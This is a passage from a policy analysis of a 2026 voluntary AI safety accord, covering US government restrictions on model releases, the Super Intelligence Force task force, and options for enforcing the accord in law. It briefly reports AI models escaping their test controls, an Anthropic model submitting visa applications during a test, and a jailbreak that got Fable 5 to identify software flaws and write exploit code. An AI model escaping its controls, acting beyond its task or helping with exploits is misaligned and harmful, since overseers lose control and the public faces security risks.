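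INPO strengthened nearly every deterrent in the earlier example. Regular inspections made discovery likely, higher premiums worked like a fine, and executives lost standing with people whose opinion they cared about. Executives also had reason to care about one another's plants, because another Three Mile Island anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The gain from cheating was smaller too, since most electricity companies then had a local monopoly and couldn't take customers from a neighbour by skimping on safety. Chemical companies had competitors and, in the early years of Responsible Care, faced almost none of these deterrents.

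Even INPO could not get the owner of Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania, to act until the government stepped in. INPO had warned about the plant for years, and the owner had changed little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that management was at fault, and the top executives left. This case supports the Atlantic Council's position better than any of the AI evidence does.

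The accord lies somewhere between the two schemes. It calls for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years. AI companies also share a reputation to some extent, since escapes at three of them in the summer of 2026 led to a pact covering six. But they compete fiercely for the same customers. Their auditors won't share one company's results with the others, no insurer takes part, and the text doesn't back the accord with an agency that could shut anything down. It will also be harder to tell whether the accord works. King and Lenox could measure the failure of Responsible Care only because a law made every plant report its emissions, and nobody publishes comparable figures on how often AI models escape their controls.

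The signatories could copy some of INPO's methods without a new law. They have promised to meet regularly, and each could bring its audit report, with trade secrets removed. A chief executive such as Zuckerberg would presumably want to avoid having the worst safety grade of the six.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

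The six-week delay is a counterexample to a strong version of Martin's argument. Anthropic had lost $8 billion the year before, yet it gave up time against its competitors without a fine or a law forcing it to. A weaker version of the argument survives, because the delay may have been good for business as well as responsible. Anthropic markets itself partly as the careful laboratory, and a company preparing to go public has a lot to lose from an escaped model. It may have judged that waiting six weeks would hurt its business less than another incident.

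The decision has very little connection to the accord. None of its four layers includes a commitment to postpone training. The closest is the first, under which a company should have controls on its models during training as well as after release, so Anthropic could describe the six weeks as time spent on those controls. But Amodei had argued for a slower pace before the accord existed, in an essay that the title of his announcement refers to. Anthropic would probably have had the same reasons to wait without the accord.

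The delay is also strange because Anthropic had withdrawn its written promise to pause nine months earlier, in February. The old policy would have required a pause for as long as certain stated conditions lasted. This time the company chose when to pause and for how long, and it can start training again whenever it likes. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a training run hasn't begun, though an auditor with access to the computing records could.

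The announcement creates no duty for the other five signatories. If they use the six weeks to get ahead, Anthropic's investors will have a good argument against the next delay.

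## Whether the government already licenses AI models in practice

Anthropic chose to delay its next model in November, but in June the Commerce Department had imposed restrictions that forced two of its models off the market for more than two weeks. Soon after those restrictions, OpenAI held back a model because the White House asked it to. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States had begun to license frontier models while denying it. If they are right, the accord's signatories have more reason to satisfy the government than the wording of their pledge suggests.

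A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A drug company, for example, must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls this approach "approval regulation" and considers how it could work for AI. Under de facto licensing, no law requires permission to release a model, but companies still need it in practice because they expect trouble if they go ahead without it. The difference matters only when a company refuses to wait for permission. An AI company that does so breaks no licensing law, unlike a drug company, but it has to guess what officials will do.

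Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), a Lawfare article on de facto licensing, is about the June framework, the government's unpublished scheme for reviewing models before release. The article came out on 13 October, two weeks after the accord was signed, and people often cite it in debates about the accord, but its summary doesn't mention the accord. Conner's argument therefore bears on how much power the government has over releases, and only indirectly on whether companies have to keep their pledge.

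### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that it could help attackers as well as defenders. Officials then argued for weeks about how strictly to treat such models. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to review them, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

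Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under a disclaimer in the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

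According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and some press reports misread them as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a model could in theory stay with them indefinitely without any official refusing its release.

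### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend against hackers. Within days, security researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website.

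On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone.

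Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily, and that Anthropic declined. The company soon received a compulsory order. Other developers almost certainly saw a connection between the refusal and the order, whether or not the administration meant them to.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had also promised to give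 the government early access to its most powerful future models and to assign staff to help with the testing.

Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because the administration had disclaimed any licensing of models four weeks earlier.

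### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at once, but two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to begin with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick had spoken to Altman the day before the report and, according to a source, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

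OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to selected organisations. The law firm Steptoe puts their number at about 20 and adds that the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI complied under protest, writing that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

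On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to launch its model broadly, after further tests by the Commerce Department's AI centre and meetings with officials. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had received a green light, and Altman told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

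The official was probably right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to ask. But OpenAI kept a finished product from its customers while officials considered it, which a company doesn't usually do if it believes it can launch whenever it likes. That conduct is better evidence of how the system worked that summer than either side's description.

### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the June framework by its deadline in early August. On 4 August officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The Next Web reports that the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified but the framework itself isn't, so officials were not legally required to keep all of it secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026)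 describes how a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for its publication. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and when Conner's article came out a month later.

Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. Leaks partly answer the first two questions.

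Sources told Axios that the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that open models are exempt and that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". This gives officials a lot of discretion, and a company with the second-best model on the market may not know whether the rules apply to it until the government tells it.

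The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the firms that would learn the framework's details. Five of the six later signed the accord. Developers of open models have largely not seen the framework, Stan reports. They may not need to see it if it exempts them, but they can't check whether it does. Semafor found people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

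Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model came out. If the framework treats a foreign institute as a trusted partner, the American government has a say in whether the institute gets early access, and the British may have to wait until the Americans have finished. If the framework forbids sharing models with foreign institutes before release, American allies would get access to a model that can break into their systems only when everybody else does. The published order does not rule out either reading.

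### The argument that this adds up to a licence

Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made his main argument in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one", he writes. He argues that the president now decides which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as the decisive step, because every later request to another company carried an implicit threat.

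Dean Ball reached much the same conclusion from the other side of politics. He served for a time in the Trump administration and writes for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the foundation published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, including, he thought, the administration.

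*Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) asks readers to imagine a United States with a large drug industry but no FDA, where officials boast that they don't license drugs. The analogy is useful because the events of the summer can be compared with features of real drug licensing.

| | New drug | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA | The Commerce Department | Officials in several offices | The NSA's director decides which models it covers |
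| Legal basis | A statute | Export control law | None; OpenAI agreed to a request | None; companies volunteer |
| Standard | Published | None published | None published | Classified |
| If the company goes ahead anyway | It breaks the law | It breaks the law if foreigners get access | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ways to challenge a refusal | Hearings and courts | Courts, within narrow limits | Nothing formal to challenge | None under the order |

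The Fable 5 case looks more like a product recall than a licence. Anthropic launched the model without asking permission, and the government intervened three days later. Only the model's return depended on official approval. GPT-5.6 fits Conner's description better, since officials examined the model beforehand, had some influence over the first customers, and were satisfied before the public got access.

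It is less certain that OpenAI agreed out of fear. Conner thinks the company must have taken note of what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so it might have accepted some delay anyway. Nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks companies are formally free to ignore the government's concerns after a review but know they could face legal and financial retaliation.

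"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair name for how the government treated the most capable closed models in June and July. It is less clear that the term describes a lasting system, because there were only two cases, both in one summer. That will depend on whether companies wait for the government's go-ahead before releasing later frontier models or release them on their own schedule.

### What the law allows

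The order's disclaimer gives companies limited protection because it applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves agencies' authority under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable 5 ten days later without violating the order. Anthropic couldn't have sued over the disclaimer, because the order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government.

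Just Security argues that the order could not have created a mandatory licence, so the framework has to be voluntary. The president invoked no statute, and without one the courts would quickly block a permit system for a huge industry, as they blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

But the letter to Anthropic was based on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president broad power over exports of sensitive technology. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) listed the export rules among the most promising of those authorities. The Commerce Department can use them to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in 2022 with Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions, although a company can still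 argue that a decision is unconstitutional.

For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary legal sense, but only to serve foreigners. Its American customers also lost access because it couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones. A company that had already checked its users' identities might keep serving its American customers under a similar order, which would make this power much less frightening. It is also debatable whether letting a foreigner type questions into a model counts as exporting it, since the weights never leave the company's servers. Anthropic complied at once, and that question seems never to have reached a judge.

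If the administration tried to turn export controls into a general system for approving releases, it would run into the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that an agency would need new legislation before it could approve or reject AI models. Congress wrote the export laws to control what leaves the country, and a rule about what Americans may use at home would go far beyond that purpose. A measure aimed at foreigners is easier to defend because courts tend to give presidents more freedom on national security.

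The First Amendment's protection of free speech could be another limit. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a licence to publish his encryption software, and a federal court agreed with him that source code is speech. But an AI model isn't much like code that a mathematician wrote for colleagues to read, and the case never produced a binding precedent, as Mark and Scher point out. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear and wants any licensing system to include free speech protections anyway.

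The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. The censor must quickly either grant the licence or go to court, where a judge must also rule promptly. Mark and Scher believe a well-designed approval scheme for AI would probably survive a challenge even if models count as speech. The June 2026 system would do much worse by the Court's standards. Anthropic got a letter without detailed reasons or an end date, and OpenAI got a request that it couldn't appeal against.

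A government demand can be unlawful even when it is called a request. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that wrote to book distributors about titles it found objectionable. The commission had no power to ban books, but the distributors took the letters as threats and stopped selling the titles. If releasing a model is a form of speech, OpenAI could have argued that it was in the same position as the distributors.

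The company would have had little reason to sue, since a lawsuit might have taken two years and cooperating took 13 days. Companies do sometimes fight the government. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and a federal judge found the designation unconstitutional, the Brennan Center notes. But that label threatened to do lasting damage. When officials ask for a short delay, waiting is usually easier than suing, so the courts may never rule on whether officials were entitled to ask.

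### The defence that the risk was real

The administration's supporters can argue that a government should act when a private company releases something dangerous, and that export controls were the tool available. Mythos 5 was dangerous by Anthropic's own account. The company said it was better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Conner concedes that the action against it "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. Axios' source gave a similar reason for the limits on GPT-5.6, saying the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

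The specific grounds for the order of 12 June look much weaker. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the test with older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the rival models it used, so others could check its claim fairly easily. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

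The remedy didn't fit the problem very well either. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards works as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Moscow. If Anthropic had been able to tell them apart, a ban on foreign users would have left the one in Ohio with full access. Perhaps the department chose the only power it could use within a day. Ball, whom Steptoe quotes, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". In a Cato Institute commentary, *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) objected that the government had singled out one company's models.

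An emergency can justify acting without a settled procedure once, which makes the defence more convincing for Fable 5 than for GPT-5.6. Nobody had reported a way around GPT-5.6's safeguards when officials asked OpenAI to hold it back. "This is what's happening with models of that caliber", Axios' source said. That is a rule for a whole class of products, which is how licensing works. The rule may well be sensible, but it is still licensing, just as the FDA licenses drugs because some are dangerous.

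### An implicit threat behind the accord

Before the six companies signed the accord, they had all seen Trump's government take Anthropic's best public model off the market with a single letter. Bove observes that another shutdown could disrupt Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would hesitate to openly refuse to hire an auditor, for fear of annoying the White House.

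This gives the pledge some force that its wording lacks, but the threat is poorly matched to the pledge's promises. It can push companies to keep a particular promise only if they know that breaking it would trigger government action, and no official appears to have linked release decisions to the four layers. The Commerce Department acted because of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, and the test in the June order measures how well a model can hack. A company with no board committee could pass that test. Anthropic had already done much of what the accord would later ask for. Before the launch, its own teams, two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic still lost the model. Other companies might conclude that they should put more effort into their relations with Lutnick than into their audits.

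Forcing a company to withdraw a model is also too severe a punishment for most breaches. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it had to withdraw. Forcing another withdrawal because an audit was three months late would hurt the customers the accord is supposed to reassure, so companies can reasonably doubt that the government would do it. The threat is most believable after a serious security failure, but the government would probably act then whether or not the company had signed the accord.

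It also does not affect all six companies equally. If the framework really exempts open models, it won't cover many of Nvidia's. Export controls would not help much against such models either, because an order to stop supplying them to foreigners comes too late once people around the world have downloaded the weights.

Just Security expects the leading firms to benefit from a system in which they help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, since smaller competitors will find it hard to get in. Secrecy adds to this advantage because firms that have read the framework have some idea of what officials want, while a start-up trying to follow the same rules would have to rely on leaks.

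Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who had welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation, is more worried about the government than about the companies. In July, he suggested in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", which libertarians usually warn against. Three weeks after the signing, he warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected speech.

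Conner warns that officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other's. They could also delay one company's model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a chatbot says about politics before allowing its release. He doesn't claim that any of this has happened, but as long as the talks are private and the standards secret, outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

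A serious objection to enforcing the accord through the government's power to delay models is that an official who can delay a model until the company hires an auditor can also delay it until the company does something else. Both delays would look the same from the outside. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic, the company most directly affected by this power, supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

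## Who could enforce the accord: the White House task force and Congress

When the six companies signed the accord, no official was in charge of it. Before the text was public, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the accord raised questions about enforcement. The administration has since put a task force in charge of it, and in December the companies accepted dates for carrying it out. Only Congress could turn the pledge into a general legal duty, and it has not done so.

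### From a committee of ten to the SI Force

Trump raised the idea of an oversight body on the day of the signing, when he said the White House was considering a 10-person committee on AI safety. Nobody seems to have explained what it would be able to do. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) in a social media post. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies.

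Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members, who are the vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, for a total of eight members including Clayton.

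The SI Force is probably the committee Trump had in mind. The timing fits, the numbers are close (eight and ten), and Curi (2026) calls the group a committee in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. But no official appears to have confirmed the link. Trump first spoke of a committee on safety, and he now wants the SI Force both to protect Americans' interests and to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Those two aims will conflict if an auditor finds a fault that would take an American company three months to fix.

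Trump set up the task force without Congress. A president can organise his own officials like this, and the group can coordinate agencies, hold meetings and write reports. But he can't give it powers over private companies that he doesn't have. The SI Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, but a charter can only assign roles inside the government. The task force therefore can't fine Meta, order Google to accept an auditor or take a model off the market.

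Some of its members run agencies that can do more. Ferguson's FTC can sue companies that deceive their customers, so his appointment partly makes up for the FTC's absence from Trump's September list of enforcers. The Pentagon can put conditions in its contracts with AI companies. As intelligence director, Clayton has no regulatory power over AI developers, although he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020 and knows how regulators work. Kupor's office manages federal employees and has no power over the signatories.

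None of the four leaders runs the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic in June. The department also manages the voluntary reviews of new models. By October, these had covered Google's models as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to Curi's sources. To penalise a signatory, Clayton would have to persuade a colleague with other priorities to use a law written for another purpose.

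The task force could find it difficult to enforce the accord, because the administration is divided. Curi reports that Wiles and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. A company that missed a commitment would probably have defenders on the task force.

### The order to report incidents

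The SI Force took its first action before its first official meeting, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force's leaders warned that delays and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

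The directive goes further than the accord in two respects. The leaders addressed it to all AI companies, so it covers Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign the accord. It also asks companies to tell the government when something goes wrong, while under the accord auditors and internal teams report only to a committee of the company's own board. But the directive has no more legal force than the accord, and the leaders said they wouldn't tolerate late reports without explaining what that would involve. The main risk for a company that kept quiet would be the sort of treatment Anthropic got in June.

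Michael is to build a system for laboratories to tell the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). This could matter more than the warning, because the government can't respond to failures it never hears about. But companies have an obvious reason to hide their failures, and a threat to punish late reports works only if officials can find out about incidents some other way.

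Aviation regulators handle the same problem more leniently. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly and it didn't cause an accident. Michael could offer AI companies something similar, but only for penalties that the federal government controls, so California could still sue.

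Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a separate working group on the accord. Cairncross heads the White House's cybersecurity office, one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June. Michael Kratsios, who heads the other, attended the December meeting with the signatories. OpenAI complied with the June request, which probably gives these officials' questions about auditors more weight than the task force's formal powers would.

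At the October meeting the SI Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after its charter was adopted, to produce its own report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Kupor told Curi that one outcome might be dividing AI regulation among several agencies. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan.

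### Whether securities law can do the work

Kupor and other officials think the accord already has strong legal backing. Curi reports that they believe outside audits and direct reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. Sacks has made a similar argument.

The intended mechanism presumably starts with what the directors know. An audit can supply evidence of intent, which investors otherwise struggle to find. Before an audit, directors can honestly say they did not know that a model could escape from its test environment. If an auditor tells them that it can, and the company keeps assuring investors that its controls work, the directors will find it hard to claim an innocent mistake.

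Company law adds some pressure. In Delaware, where Alphabet and Nvidia are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for consciously ignoring warnings about a serious risk. Boeing's shareholders sued after two 737 MAX crashes, arguing that the board had failed to monitor safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. The accord's fourth layer, the board committee, makes such claims easier because the minutes of a committee that receives audit reports show what its members read.

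Safety advocates reply that these laws apply only after the damage is done, The News International reports. They are largely right about lawsuits, since shareholders rarely sue until the share price has fallen. Fear of a lawsuit surely influences directors beforehand to some extent, as Kupor could answer, but it also gives them a reason to prefer a less thorough auditor. If written findings create liability, a cautious lawyer might advise the board to keep the audit narrow. Securities law would work much better alongside a rule on what the audit has to cover, and the administration hasn't proposed one.

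The argument also covers only harm to investors, so it would not apply if a model broke into a hospital's network but the developer's shares kept rising.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December members of the SI Force met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on dates. Stan lists five commitments from the statement the White House published that evening. The last column of the table shows how far an outsider could check each one.

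| Deadline | Commitment by each company | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
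| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee exists, and perhaps whether it met |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because from 1 January 2027 a company that says it is still looking for an auditor will be admitting that it is late. The companies' record after the Seoul summit also suggests that deadlines help.

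The companies made a weaker promise about the board committee. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. The wording may be softer because directors, rather than chief executives, control the board's committees. But a company whose committee doesn't meet until June could say that it had aimed for January and missed.

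The committee is supposed to review the company's "compliance with the Accord". Critics can use this phrase to argue that the accord imposes requirements, since a company can't comply with something that requires nothing. An executive who agreed to a compliance review will have trouble arguing later that the four layers were only opinions about good practice.

The wording on the controls also changed slightly. In September the companies wrote that models should not hack or access technical systems in "unintended ways", while the December statement uses "unexpected ways". The change may mean nothing, but the new wording is a worse standard if read literally, because another escape would hardly be unexpected to a developer that knows its models tend to break out of tests.

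The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit takes weeks or months, so most committees will probably hold their first meeting without an audit report. They could check that the team exists and that the company has signed a contract with an auditor, but they would have little evidence about whether the controls work.

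The companies also did not agree on a date for finishing an audit. A signatory could hire a firm on 30 December, schedule the work for the autumn of 2027 and still meet every deadline in the table. The "minimum internal standards" are just as flexible, since "internal" suggests that each company writes its own. Nvidia's minimum might then be far below Anthropic's.

The White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The simplest penalty would be for the working group to publish a list in January of which companies had named an auditor. That would cost nothing and need no new powers. But officials would then be publicizing the failure of their own agreement, and they could more easily accept a vague assurance and report success.

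It is also unclear whether the companies themselves promised to meet the dates. The White House published them, and nobody appears to have released a new document with the companies' signatures. A signatory could claim that officials had overstated what its representative agreed to. That claim would be embarrassing after a meeting of this kind, but it might help the company defend itself in a deception case, unless it had repeated the dates itself.

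### What Congress has tried

On the day of the signing, one senator's objection blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Its supporters had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a lengthy debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. One objection is little evidence of how the other 99 senators would have voted. The Senate can still consider the bill the ordinary way, but that is slow and usually takes 60 votes to end debate.

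Two other proposals, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, deal with the government's power over frontier models. In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress described them as early attempts to address some of the problems with the way Trump's officials had been restricting models. Both will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to start again in the Congress that voters elected in November, with new committees and perhaps new sponsors.

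The states are moving faster. In September, California became the first to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International, which also reports that both state and federal draft legislation include internal controls and outside auditors. The companies therefore pledged to do voluntarily some of what lawmakers were already proposing to require. They may have hoped to make a law look unnecessary, but they may equally have chosen these measures because everybody already agreed on them.

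### What a law would have to contain

The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's four steps into law, but a statute that repeated the accord word for word would be nearly as hard to enforce as the accord itself. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, prefers "will" or "shall" to "should". Changing the verb would create a duty, but a court would still have to work out what the duty was.

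The auditor clause would need many additions to be enforceable. An enforceable version might require every developer of a covered frontier model to send a named agency a yearly report from an accredited auditor, covering unreleased models as well as public ones. Lawmakers would have to define a covered model, decide who accredits auditors, give the agency a right to see the evidence behind the report, and set a penalty. Each decision would address an objection critics have raised. For example, Tom Wheeler's complaint that companies define their own oversight is mostly about scope, and Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to the government.

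Lawmakers would need to set the penalty carefully because the companies differ so much in size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial for all of them. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For Alphabet, with revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, 3% would be about $12 billion. For Anthropic, with $4.6 billion, it would have been $138 million, which might not deter a company that stood to gain $500 million by releasing a model early. A fast-growing laboratory can have a very dangerous model while its sales are still fairly modest. Lawmakers could address this by letting the agency delay a release until the audit is finished, which would hurt a small company as much as a large one.

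A power to delay releases brings back the risk that officials will abuse it, which Conner's proposals mostly address. He wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models and to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict one. Whatever law the president relied on, the government would have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. The same protections would apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

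Conner wrote this before the accord existed, and he was concerned with the government's conduct more than the companies'. But his proposal would also help to enforce a codified accord, because it would create a penalty that officials could use without improvising. In June, officials could only do nothing or use export law to force Anthropic's models off the market. Letting a judge review a restriction within days would make it safer to give officials the power to impose one.

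The congressional override is the weakest of his safeguards. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it; it has to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. In 2019 Congress voted to end the national emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. A time limit would protect companies better. If a restriction expired after 30 days unless Congress or a court extended it, the president would have to persuade one of them to keep a model off the market any longer.

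Conner also called for hearings, which don't need the president's signature. A committee can summon executives, demand documents and question witnesses under oath. In January it could ask all six companies who their auditor is, what the contract covers and when the report is due. Executives who lied would risk prosecution, and refusing to answer would attract a lot of attention. Hearings can't punish a company for having a bad auditor, but they would make public some of the information that the signatories never promised to publish. Conner suspected that the outgoing Congress might avoid the subject for fear of upsetting the administration, and he wanted the next one to make it the top priority.

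### The veto and the case for a lighter law

Kupor disputes that the administration has neglected AI policy. He told Curi that the worst thing officials could do is assume "a static set of knowledge" and base rules on it that have unintended consequences. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point at the signing, when he called earlier proposals obsolete.

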